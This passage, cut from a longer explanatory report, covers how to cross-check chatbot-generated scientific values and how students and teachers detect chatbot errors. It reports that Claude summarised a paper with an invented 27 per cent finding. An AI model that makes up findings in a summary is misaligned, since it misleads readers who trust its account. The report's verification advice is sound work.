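| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 6.296 | 15.788 | 1.001 |

Every altered radius is 21 per cent too large and every altered period 33 per cent too long. The units are right, the outer planets take longer to orbit than the inner ones, and the ratio of radius cubed to period squared gives the Sun's correct mass to within 0.1 per cent. A reader can tell that the table is wrong from one known value, because the Earth does not take 1.331 years to orbit the Sun. Few readers would know such a value for a system of little-known planets.

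A chatbot is unlikely to stretch a whole table this way by accident. It is more likely to recall one distance wrongly and calculate the period from it. If it gives Mars's distance from the Sun as 1.54 AU and runs a program to apply Kepler's law, it will get a period of 1.91 years instead of 1.88. The two numbers agree with each other and with the Sun's mass, so only a comparison with the measured orbit of Mars can reveal the mistake.

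## Checking against independent sources, software and other chatbots

A reader can open a standard table and find the mistake in the chatbot's orbit for Mars in less than a minute. Comparing a chatbot's answer with a source independent of the chatbot is called a cross-check.

A source is independent if a mistake behind the chatbot's number could not also have affected the source. A second chat with the same model is not independent, because it uses the same weights. The step in the NOVA lesson that sends students back to the chatbot that simulated their planets is not an independent check either. Ten websites count as one source if nine copied the tenth. A web page can't serve as a check if its author got the number from a chatbot.

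Good databases can also rely on the same source. The steam calculator of the US standards institute NIST and the program CoolProp use the same published equation for water. If their results agree, both probably apply the equation correctly, but the equation itself could still be slightly off. Either is good enough for checking a chatbot.

### A procedure for cross-checking

A cross-check starts with the primary record, which is the paper, database entry or official table where the people who measured or evaluated a value published it. An encyclopedia or search result can lead to that record but may have copied the value wrongly.

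The record must describe the same quantity as the chatbot's answer. "The length of a day on Venus" is 243 Earth days if it means one rotation relative to the stars, and 117 if it means the time from one noon to the next. A chatbot that gives 117 is correct under the second meaning, but a student who compares it with 243 will think the chatbot is wrong.

Values also depend on conditions such as temperature. Solid copper has a density of 8.96 g/cm³ at room temperature, while liquid copper just above its melting point has a density of about 8.0 g/cm³. Units need checking too, especially in tables whose column headings contain a multiplier. If the heading is "10⁻⁶ per kelvin" and the entry is 16.5, the value is 0.0000165 per kelvin.

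It makes sense to compare the numbers only after this, allowing for the uncertainty in the record. For example, the recommended value of the gravitational constant is 6.67430(15) × 10⁻¹¹ N·m²/kg², where the digits in brackets are the standard uncertainty in the last two places, 0.00015 × 10⁻¹¹ N·m²/kg².

| Chatbot's answer (× 10⁻¹¹) | Difference from reference value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6.674 | 0.00030 | Correct, rounded to four digits |
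| 6.67408 | 0.00022 | Out of date: the value recommended in 2014 |
| 6.67530 | 0.00100 | Wrong: nearly seven times the uncertainty |

The first answer is further from the reference value than the second, but it claims less precision, so it is not an error.

When both numbers come with uncertainties, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the measurements are independent, the difference should be compared with

√(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

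Two results can ordinarily differ by up to about twice their combined uncertainty. In Low and Kalender's study, the students' two results for one spring were 50.86 ± 2.80 and 65.97 ± 0.75 newtons per metre. These differ by 15.11, which is more than five times their combined uncertainty of 2.90.

The last step is to record the source and its version, the conditions, and the date of the check. Databases change, so a note such as "checked online" is not enough for someone else to repeat the comparison.

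### Where to find reference values

The standard source for physical constants is CODATA, an international committee that every few years combines the relevant measurements into one consistent set of recommended values. NIST publishes the list online. Some entries, such as the speed of light and the Planck constant, are exact by definition.

NIST's Chemistry WebBook holds melting and boiling points, heats of formation, spectra and other data on thousands of compounds. It often lists several measurements of the same property and cites the paper for each, so a reader can see how well laboratories agree. Its fluid calculator covers several dozen substances, including water and the refrigerant R-134a. It also lets users choose the zero point for enthalpy, the setting that caused trouble in the steam-table test.

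For past weather, ERA5 gives hourly temperature, wind, rain and many other quantities worldwide since 1940, on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart. It suits questions about a region's climate, but for a single mountain village, the record of a nearby weather station is better.

The NASA Exoplanet Archive lists the masses, radii and orbits of thousands of planets, along with the papers that reported them. A cross-check of a planet's density should use a row from a single paper, not one from the composite table.

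### How search, databases and code change the error

A chatbot with tools can carry out part of this procedure by itself. It can avoid most arithmetic mistakes by running code, and most recall errors by querying a database, provided the query is correct. The models' steam lookups, for example, were nearly perfect when they used CoolProp.

Other kinds of error remain, such as reading the wrong column of a table. In a steam table, the heat needed to boil a kilogram of water at 100 °C is 2,257 kilojoules, and a neighbouring column gives the total enthalpy of the steam, 2,676 kilojoules. A chatbot that takes the second number for the first gives an answer that is 19 per cent too high, even though the number comes from a reliable source, has the right unit and is a plausible size.

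Search can also make several models agree on the same mistake. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, with and without a system that retrieved documents for them. With retrieval, agreement between the models rose on 106 questions. The majority was right on 95 of those and wrong on the other 11, or about one in ten. The questions were about medical images and diagnoses, so the proportion may be different for physical data.

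### Values taken from papers

Claude Sonnet 4 compiled a database of solar cells from papers, and nearly all its entries satisfy the formula for efficiency. This does not show that the entries are accurate, because the four values in the formula would still satisfy it if the model had copied them all from the row for a different cell.

Measuring accuracy requires checking entries against the papers, but a random sample is enough. If 6 per cent of the entries in a large table were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time. Someone who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6 per cent. The sample has to be random because the first 50 entries may all come from the papers with the clearest tables.

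A summary is riskier than a table, because a number in running text has no row or column to trace it to. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written, and the summary stated that poetry improves memory by 27 per cent (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). The paper analyses poems about environmental change that people wrote at community workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not study memory, and the 27 per cent figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also gave the wrong year.

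The laws of physics could not have exposed the error, because a 27 per cent effect is plausible, and nothing else in the summary conflicted with it. Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the text or only the title, so it is unclear whether the model misread the paper or made up a summary without it. Either way, searching the original for "27" would have shown within seconds whether the figure was there.

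His own routine is to ask for the source of every number he intends to repeat, along with the exact sentence that supports it, and then to open the source. He estimates that this takes about two minutes per figure, or ten with some reading around it. Asking is not a cross-check by itself because, as he points out, a chatbot can invent both the source and the quoted sentence, although in his experience invented references have become rare.

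He now more often finds a real source with an exaggerated summary. He cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of which generalised more broadly than the original texts. In a comparison of summaries of 100 medical articles, those by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. This can make a correct number misleading. For example, if a paper reports that one heat-treated sample was 27 per cent stronger, a summary stating that heat treatment makes the alloy 27 per cent stronger gives the right figure but wrongly applies it to the alloy in general.

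### A website of invented statistics

A chatbot's source can itself be worthless, so opening it is not enough. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how websites become visible in chatbots' answers, bought a new web address and had GPT-4.1 write 50,000 pages of statistics in one day (Yesilyurt, 2026, *Publish stats, get cited*). The pages covered marketing, social media, online shopping and web technology in 200 countries. Every number was invented, and he checked none of them. The project, including 15,000 pages of lists he added later, cost about $50.

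Google indexed almost the whole site within a week, but the site almost disappeared from its results after two updates to its search system. Seven months after the launch, ChatGPT was still opening the site's pages while answering users, about 72,000 times in 30 days. More than 330 other websites linked to the site, including those of Shopify and DHL. Yesilyurt reports that the site's numbers also appeared in an academic paper and a bank's investment research.

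A chatbot repeats an invented figure, and someone copies it into a report with a source and a year. A person who then looks for a second source will find that report, and its figure will match exactly because it was copied from the chatbot. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026), a German news report, relays the term "citation laundering" for this process.

The size of the effect is uncertain. KIberblick points out that Yesilyurt's employer, Peec AI, sells services to companies that want to appear in chatbots' answers, that outsiders cannot verify his figures, and that he does not identify the paper or the bank. ChatGPT may also open a page and ignore it, so a fetch is not the same as a citation. A link from a company's website does not prove that the company repeated a false number.

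The subject probably helped the site too. Few reliable publishers offer statistics on topics like social-media marketing in each of 200 countries, so an invented page has little competition, whereas a fake page on the density of copper would compete with thousands of correct ones. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on an experiment in which four AI search tools cited a made-up concept within a week of its publication, but attempts on other topics mostly had no effect. The scientific values most at risk are therefore presumably the obscure ones, for which a search may find only one page.

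A reader can recognise such a page because it gives thousands of numbers with no information about who measured them, how or when. It is therefore not a primary record, and the procedure above rules it out.

### Do different chatbots make the same mistakes?

Asking a second chatbot is easier than finding a record, but it can miss errors because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

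Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model is right on 70 per cent of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49 per cent of questions and both wrong on 9 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer to a third of the questions they both get wrong, or 3 per cent of all questions, an answer they agree on will be right 94 per cent of the time (49 out of 52). Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 60 per cent and both wrong on 20 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, or 12 per cent of all questions, an answer they agree on will be right only 83 per cent of the time (60 out of 72).

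Models share more errors when they come from the same company or are built on the same design. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Different brand names also don't guarantee that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

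Newer tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test with 359 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering, votes among the best models were little more accurate than the best one alone, because those models tended to fail on the same questions. Ding found in an exploratory check that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers to hard science questions more often than chance would explain.

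All these tests use multiple-choice questions, which make wrong answers more likely to match. Two chatbots that each guess a density to two decimal places will rarely give the same wrong value, unless both learned it from the same text. Agreement on a measured value to several digits is therefore better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement on one of four options. But chatbots can share an error without giving the same number, if their answers are all too high or all too low.

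*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this for 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between their errors was 0.77 on average, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* models have errors of the same typical size *σ*, no overall bias and a correlation of *r*, then the average of their answers has a typical error of

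*σ* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*]

For three models with *r* = 0.77 this is 0.92*σ*, so averaging removes only 8 per cent of the error, compared with 32 per cent for three people with *r* = 0.2. The correlation may well be lower for recalled values, because the forecasts were probabilities of events. If an event happens, everyone who gave it a 60 per cent chance is 40 points too low, whatever their reasons.

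### When a panel of models does help

A second model can be useful even when models share errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's most frequent answer was right 11 times. The majority answer of a panel of models from different companies was right 17 times, the highest score possible from those solutions. Having the model score its own solutions gave the worst result, with 9 right.

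On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are surprisingly low for models from 2025 and 2026, given that guessing among four options yields 25 per cent. The set-up may therefore have lowered the models' accuracy.

Liu also derived the probability that all *M* models in a panel agree on the same wrong answer, an error that no comparison between them can reveal:

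*s*ᴹ × ∏ [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*), with *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

The product runs over *j* from 0 to *M* − 1. Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, picks the most tempting wrong answer.

For four models with *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.8 whose errors are unrelated, the product is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, and the panel agrees on a wrong answer 0.07 per cent of the time. If *ρ* is 0.5, then *k* = 1 and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 × 0.8, or 0.070. The panel then agrees on a wrong answer 2.9 per cent of the time, over forty times as often, although each model is as accurate as before.

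In the experiments, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the competition problems, but it did on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions (3 per cent), all in physics or chemistry. In one of them, the models chose 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gives 11.44 kilojoules per gram. These values are equivalent for a compound with a molar mass of 166 grams per mole, so a reader has to convert the units before deciding whether the models or the key is wrong.

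A second chatbot, like a second chat, is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first. Even when two models agree, users still need to check anything important against the record.

### Chatbots as examiners

A user can also show a second model a finished piece of work and ask it to find mistakes. Errors that the models share weaken this check too. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

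Geisler and Kortemeyer (*When AI Evaluates Its Own Work*, 2026) tested this kind of marking on physics exercises. In 2025, 34 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had a chatbot write 543 practice problems to help them prepare for an exam. Kortemeyer, who had taught introductory physics for over two decades, read and solved them all, which took several days. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini then judged the same problems.

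Geisler and Kortemeyer scored each judgement with F1, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are right. They calculated F1 separately for good and faulty problems and averaged the two, so that the faulty problems counted equally despite being rarer.

| Question about the problem | Best F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot's solution correct? | 0.83 | 86% |
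| Can the problem be solved? | 0.61 | 91% |
| Is it clear what the problem asks? | 0.59 | 94% |
| Does it contain all the necessary information? | 0.58 | 80% |

A judge can score well in the accuracy column and still miss most faults. If 10 problems in 100 are unsolvable, a judge that calls every problem solvable is 90 per cent accurate but finds none of the faults. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the judge, o3-mini, recognised only about a fifth of the unsolvable problems. They also suggest that roughly 28 per cent of the chatbot's solutions were wrong, and that o3-mini caught about three quarters of these. Giving it more time to reason did not improve the result.

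Unrealistic data were too rare to test. The only case was a freight train with a mass of 5,000 kilograms, about as much as a small truck, and o3-mini flagged it.

The three judges are old models, but a later test found similar weaknesses in newer ones. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 683 plans for experiments with medical sensors, of which 377 had a fatal fault, 74 had a minor one and 232 were sound. It tested whether six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, could tell these three groups apart.

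One group of plans violates the sampling theorem. To record a signal that contains frequencies up to 500 hertz, an instrument must take more than 1,000 readings per second. At 500 readings per second, a vibration at 400 hertz produces the same readings as one at 100 hertz, and no later processing can tell them apart. The table shows how many of the fatal faults each examiner recognised as fatal.

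| Examiner | All 377 fatal faults | 67 sampling faults |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Graduate students | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| People without training | 50.9% | 17.9% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 43.2% | 37.3% |

GPT-5.5's good result comes partly from labelling most plans "fatal". It labelled 54.6 per cent of all plans correctly, slightly below the 55.2 per cent it would have scored by labelling every plan "fatal". These figures imply that it correctly labelled only about 57 of the 306 plans without a fatal fault. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most balanced performance, with an average F1 of 0.53 over the three labels.

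The paper reports that the models wrongly faulted 21 per cent of the sound plans on average, but this figure cannot be right as defined. If GPT-5.5 labelled at most 57 of the 232 sound plans correctly, it wrongly faulted at least 175, or 75 per cent. The same calculation for all six models, when each voted three times, gives an average of at least 41 per cent.

Liu and colleagues examined 76 fatal faults that DeepSeek V4 Flash had missed. The model failed to detect 41 of them, and it detected the other 35 but rated them as minor. In one plan, the fault was a metal plate between the patient and the radar meant to measure heartbeat and breathing. The rest of that plan is detailed and professional, and the researchers think this completeness misleads the models. The models were weakest on faults that have to be inferred from several parts of a plan.

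Some labels depend on medical practice rather than physics. One "fatal" plan checks a blood-pressure sensor against a catheter in the arteries of healthy volunteers, which is possible but hard to justify ethically. A model that called this a minor issue misjudged medical practice. The human results also come from only two experts and three graduate students.

The test also compared the same models with and without a program that checked each plan against some computable limits and gave the model a report. With the program, the average share of fatal faults that the models caught fell from 59 to 54 per cent, and for GPT-5.5 it fell from 83 to 75 per cent. The program covered only some of the limits, so a clean report may have made the models less likely to detect other faults. A student who runs only a unit check could miss other errors in the same way.

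Comparing several answers from the same model gave a better warning of errors. When three answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed, the label was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when they did not all agree.

A reader with some knowledge of a subject can check a chatbot's work by questioning it, as the physicists Geisler and Kortemeyer did with a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. They asked it for a problem about a toy car of 0.20 kilograms in a vertical loop with a radius of 0.40 metres. Three parts were sound, and the model solved them correctly. But an optional part on friction had students approximate the force of the track on the car as *mg* + *mv*²/*R* all the way round. When the researchers questioned this, the model replied that the approximation made the integral easier.

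The formula holds at the bottom of the loop, where the track has to support the car's weight as well as turn the car. At the top, gravity helps turn the car, so the force from the track is *mv*²/*R* − *mg*. If the car starts from a height of 1.50 metres, *v*² at the top is 2 × 9.81 × 0.70, or 13.7 m²/s². The correct force is then 6.87 − 1.96 = 4.9 newtons, not the 8.8 newtons given by the suggested approximation. The correct value is also the answer to an earlier part of the same problem.

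## What students and teachers notice, and how checking is taught

Geisler and Kortemeyer noticed the wrong formula for the toy car because they know mechanics well. Students often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well, so they may miss errors that a physicist would catch. Most research on whether students notice errors uses worked solutions to physics problems, so it provides less evidence about recalled values such as densities, which a student cannot derive by reasoning.

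### Engineering students and GPT-5.1

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. To find examples, they first gave the model screenshots of 46 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics, 100 times each. It was right 76 per cent of the time in mechanics and 57 per cent in electricity and magnetism. The two wrong solutions shown to students repeated errors that the model had made in most of its attempts, so asking it again would probably not have exposed them.

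Each solution gave an answer and a brief reason. The students had to decide, without using AI, whether it was correct and state how confident they were.

| Solution | Status | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 of 38 |

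Students accepted wrong solutions in 7.9 per cent of cases and rejected correct ones in 21.1 per cent. One sentence in the paper's results section mistakenly describes students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones.

These students had reason to be suspicious, because the survey had already asked how well they thought they could detect AI hallucinations, and half of the solutions were wrong. Errors are rarer in ordinary use. If students judged 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them wrong, and made mistakes at the same rates as in the survey, they would accept only about 4 of the wrong answers but reject about 200 correct ones. About four out of five of the answers they rejected would be correct.

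Students who used AI more frequently tended to judge fewer solutions correctly, with a correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca take this to mean that frequent users are worse at detecting hallucinations. But the score counted all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have been too suspicious, or may have known less physics. Most students reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong.

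### Ratings from 2023

Students did worse in an earlier study with an older model. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) had 27 students with a background in physics use GPT-3.5 on four problems adapted from a physics Olympiad. The researchers had chosen problems that the model could not solve directly. Experts judged about 22 per cent of its answers correct, while the students rated 47 per cent as good, 29 per cent as neutral and 24 per cent as bad.

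The paper reports that students took 57 per cent of the wrong answers to be correct. That figure fits the others only if it excludes neutral ratings. With those included, students probably rated between a third and two fifths of the wrong answers as good.

The ChatGPT users scored 1.0 out of 12 points on average, compared with 1.8 for 12 students who used a search engine. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and most of the search-engine group took part online, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

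In February 2023, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein showed physics students at the University of Göttingen four answers to each of three questions (*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, 2023). They attributed all four to ChatGPT, but had written the correct one themselves. The other three, which ChatGPT did write, were wrong, incomplete or misleading. On the easiest question, students rated the correct answer 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy. The published averages imply a rating of about 2.1 for the ChatGPT answers, although students rated the language of these answers about 3.6.

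The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs it. Friction with the bottom of the glass sets up a slow circulation that carries the scraps inwards. One ChatGPT answer wrongly attributed the effect to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents", and students rated it almost as accurate as the correct explanation. Students who thought they knew the topic well were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the two easier questions, but not on the hardest, which was new to most of them.

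### Caution when every solution is correct

*Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026) describes a class of 20 future physics teachers in Uruguay. The students first wrote down three features they would examine in a classmate's solution. They then spent about 75 minutes in small groups on a problem about the electric field near a charged rod. Afterward, each student asked a chatbot to solve it. Seventeen used ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 mini, and three used Gemini 3 Flash.

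After reading the chatbot's solution once, no student accepted it as valid. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two points, and four did not accept it. The researchers checked all 20 solutions and found them correct.

The result shows that the students were cautious, but not that they could find errors, because the solutions contained none. Someone who answered "I would need to check" to every solution would have done just as well. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the preparation made the students cautious or they would have been cautious without it.

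Twelve of the 20 had not reached a consistent result of their own, mainly because they struggled with the integrals, which add up the effects of all the small pieces of the rod. Many of them could not follow the integrals in the chatbot's solution either. One wrote that they could not accept the solution because they did not know whether the integration steps were correct.

The problem itself shows why simpler checks cannot fully replace the integral. For a rod of length *L* with charge *λ* per metre, the field at a distance *d* from one end, measured at right angles to the rod, has a perpendicular component of

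*E* = *kλL* / (*d*√(*d*² + *L*²))

where *k* is Coulomb's constant. Far from the rod, this becomes *kλL*/*d*², the field of a single point with the rod's total charge. Very close to the end, it becomes *kλ*/*d*. Now suppose a chatbot made a mistake in the integral and gave

*E* = *kλL* / (*d*(*d* + *L*))

This formula has the right units and gives the right result in both limiting cases. But at a distance equal to the rod's length, it gives 0.50 *kλ*/*d* instead of the correct 0.71 *kλ*/*d*. A student could discover the error without solving the integral by dividing the rod into ten pieces and adding their fields in a spreadsheet, which also gives 0.71. However, that requires knowing how much each piece contributes, and the twelve students had difficulty setting up this sum.

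### Trust in formulas in a school laboratory

Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024), in *Generative AI as a lab partner*, filmed seven groups of Swedish high school students, 19 students in all, during a lab session in March 2024. The students used GPT-3.5 while measuring the speed of sound with a device that holds small particles in the air between two loudspeakers. The instructions deliberately left out the formulas, so most groups had to look for them.

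The three groups that had checked ChatGPT's facts most carefully told the researchers that it was reliable for physics formulas, because they saw no reason for anyone to put false ones in its training data. One of these groups had received two formulas. The first gave a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and the second gave about 344. The students knew that the second was more reasonable, but one of them, Fabian (a pseudonym), still believed that the first formula was right and might only have the wrong units.

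Fabian was right about this formula, which had the correct form but came with a gas constant in the wrong units. But the general argument is mistaken, because a language model can combine a correct equation with an unsuitable constant even if every text it learned from was correct. The group caught the error because they knew roughly how fast sound travels.

Another group, unable to complete its analysis, asked ChatGPT for the speed of sound at 22 °C and adopted the answer, 344 metres per second, as its result. The value is right, but the students learned nothing from it about their experiment. At 40,000 hertz, sound has a wavelength of 8.6 millimetres, and particles can float at points half a wavelength, or 4.3 millimetres, apart. A group that mistook this distance for the whole wavelength would calculate a speed of 172 metres per second. It could find the missing factor of two by comparing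 its result with 344, but would miss the mistake if it simply replaced the result.

Asking more questions did not always help. One of the two most successful groups questioned ChatGPT repeatedly about how the particles float and compared the replies with what they knew. They had been close to the correct explanation, in which the waves from the two loudspeakers combine, but ended up wrongly believing that air particles push the object up from below. They had not yet studied waves, so they had little basis for challenging the replies.

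### What physics professors do

Skogvoll and Odden (2025) interviewed 12 physics professors at a Scandinavian university in 2024 for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools*. Eleven had tested chatbots on questions from their own fields, and ten stressed the need to examine the answers critically. Seven had set this as a task for their students.

One professor, called William in the paper, wrote exam questions that presented an AI-generated solution and asked students to find the errors. He wanted to test whether they knew the physics and to warn them against trusting ChatGPT. Eight professors had changed their exams because of AI or decided to keep formats that limit its use, such as oral exams.

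The interviews recorded what the professors did and thought but not what their students learned, so they cannot show whether any of this worked. One professor had hoped students would use the chatbot to discuss physics problems, but found that hardly anyone did.

### Attempting the problem first

A student who has attempted a problem has something to compare the chatbot's solution with. In Suárez and González's class, students who had solved at least part of the problem could examine signs, units and the logic of the procedure. But the researchers did not measure learning gains, and a student's own attempt can also mislead them.

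Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026), in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, compared this method with guided criticism in 24 introductory physics laboratory groups. Fifteen groups solved a problem about a ball rolling down a slope. The other nine criticised an AI solution to the same problem, guided by 15 questions. All the groups then judged a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem about a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The main fault in o4-mini's solution was skipping the numerical calculation and only sketching how the ball's height would change.

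Many groups that had solved the first problem accepted the AI solution because it looked polished. Several others rejected parts of it because of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised criticism were more likely to find the faults experts had found, including the missing calculation and undefined symbols. The researchers assigned whole laboratory sections to each method and call the comparison exploratory. They did not test whether either method improved the students' physics.

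A larger experiment outside physics gives some support to thinking before using AI. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, the AI would write text only after a participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. In another, people waited equally long for the AI's help, whatever they had written. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors. The two groups were about equally good at identifying flawed passages, but those who had to think first classified the errors better and finished sooner. The passages contained arguments and evidence from texts, so the result may not hold for tables of measurements. The experiment did not test for learning gains.

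### Written criteria

A list of questions gives students something to look for besides good writing. The nine groups in Borse and colleagues' study had a list of questions about the description of the problem, the choice of physics, its application, the mathematics and the logic. For a table of numbers, a teacher could ask about units, size, limiting cases, links between columns and the source of each value.

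*Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024) examined how using criteria to reflect on ChatGPT's answers affects future physics teachers' opinions of them. According to Suárez and González, the criteria helped the participants judge the answers more critically and recognise their limitations. The study did not measure learning gains. Being more critical doesn't always mean judging better, since Deutsch and Oca's students rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions.

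### Error-finding tasks

Talkington and Molzahn (2025) have used William's kind of exam question for longer, in an electric power course at Georgia Tech in the United States, and report the results in *VArsity*. In autumn 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all the errors in a solution by GPT-4. In spring 2025, only 11 of 30 students found all three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1, and 7 found none.

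GPT-4's solution contained nearly a dozen mistakes, including a resistance-like quantity of 4,167 ohms that should have been about 4.2 ohms. Estimating the quantity's size would catch that error. The arithmetic in o1's solution was mostly correct, but the design was poor.

The task was to limit reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work. The load's reactive power varied between −36 and 60 units, and students could add an inductor and a capacitor with a switch to offset it. The o1 model's design offset it exactly at both ends of the range, which left up to 48 units in the middle. Offsetting it exactly at −12 and 36 instead leaves no more than 24 units anywhere. o1's main calculation was internally consistent, so a consistency check would not have revealed the better design.

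One student solved the problem before looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to continue. Agreement between a student and a chatbot can therefore be as misleading as agreement between two chatbots.

The exam problems differed between the two years, so the results do not isolate the effect of the newer model. The results also describe exam performance, and Talkington and Molzahn did not measure whether the exercise improved later learning. Better evidence that students can learn from wrong solutions in general comes from experiments cited in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026). In those experiments, studying incorrect examples, usually alongside correct ones, improved students' understanding of concepts, most of all when prompts asked them to explain the important features. The experiments did not use chatbot answers. For chatbot solutions,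 the paper suggests asking students to identify the first invalid step, explain why it fails and propose a correction.

Teachers may also run out of errors that chatbots make on their own. Shortly after the 2025 course, OpenAI released o3, which solved the reactive-power problem essentially correctly. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, frameworks of straight bars such as those in bridges. The leading models solved nearly all of them, and every model found nearly all the errors researchers had planted in simulated student work. Teachers can still plant errors, but students may be able to use a chatbot to find them.

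### Comparison with real data

Students can also compare a chatbot's data with their own measurements. In Low and Kalender's spring study, the results of the two methods disagreed only in the real measurements. A class can investigate why, for example by checking whether someone mistimed the oscillations or read the ruler from an angle.

The method also shows students that a neat result is not necessarily a better measurement, but Low and Kalender did not test what students learned from the comparison. Students in the Swedish study had both their own data and a reference value from ChatGPT, yet one group discarded its data. A teacher who wants a comparison may have to collect students' results before they open the chatbot.

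### Should teachers use chatbot data in class?

A simulation can give students data that a school could not collect, as in the NOVA lesson on planets around other stars. It also costs little and can give every group a different table. *How ChatGPT Could Help Educators Teach Physics*, an American Physical Society (APS) article, describes other uses. Yasemin Kalender, co-author of the spring study, found that ChatGPT's code could save students from spending laboratory time on programming errors. Zhongzhou Chen of the University of Central Florida had ChatGPT write plausible misinformation about climate change, which a colleague used to teach students about logical fallacies. In both the planet lesson and the climate course, a teacher who knows about faults in the material can make them part of the exercise.

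The argument against using chatbot data in class is that students can learn something false from faults the teacher has not noticed. A class that trusted the planet table might conclude that Kepler's law is only approximate, or blame its own arithmetic. According to APS, ChatGPT also made mistakes in error propagation (working out how uncertainties in measurements affect a result), which students already find difficult. Students who receive finished data also do not learn how to handle a drifting balance or a loose cable.

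Kalender also worries about losing "productive struggle", the moderate difficulty that people need in order to learn. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *TrussTutor-Bench* cites a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school students, in which free access to GPT-4 improved their results on practice problems but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version designed to support learning largely removed the harm. In another study it cites, an AI tutor roughly doubled learning gains in a university physics course. Both studies measured learning, but they concerned tutoring rather than invented data or training in how to check it.

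In both studies, the developers had given the model verified solutions instead of relying on what it generated. A teacher can do the same with data by checking a simulated table before the lesson and labelling it as simulated. Where real measurements are freely available, as they are for thousands of planets, using them avoids invented values. Students can still ask a chatbot for the same numbers and look for differences.
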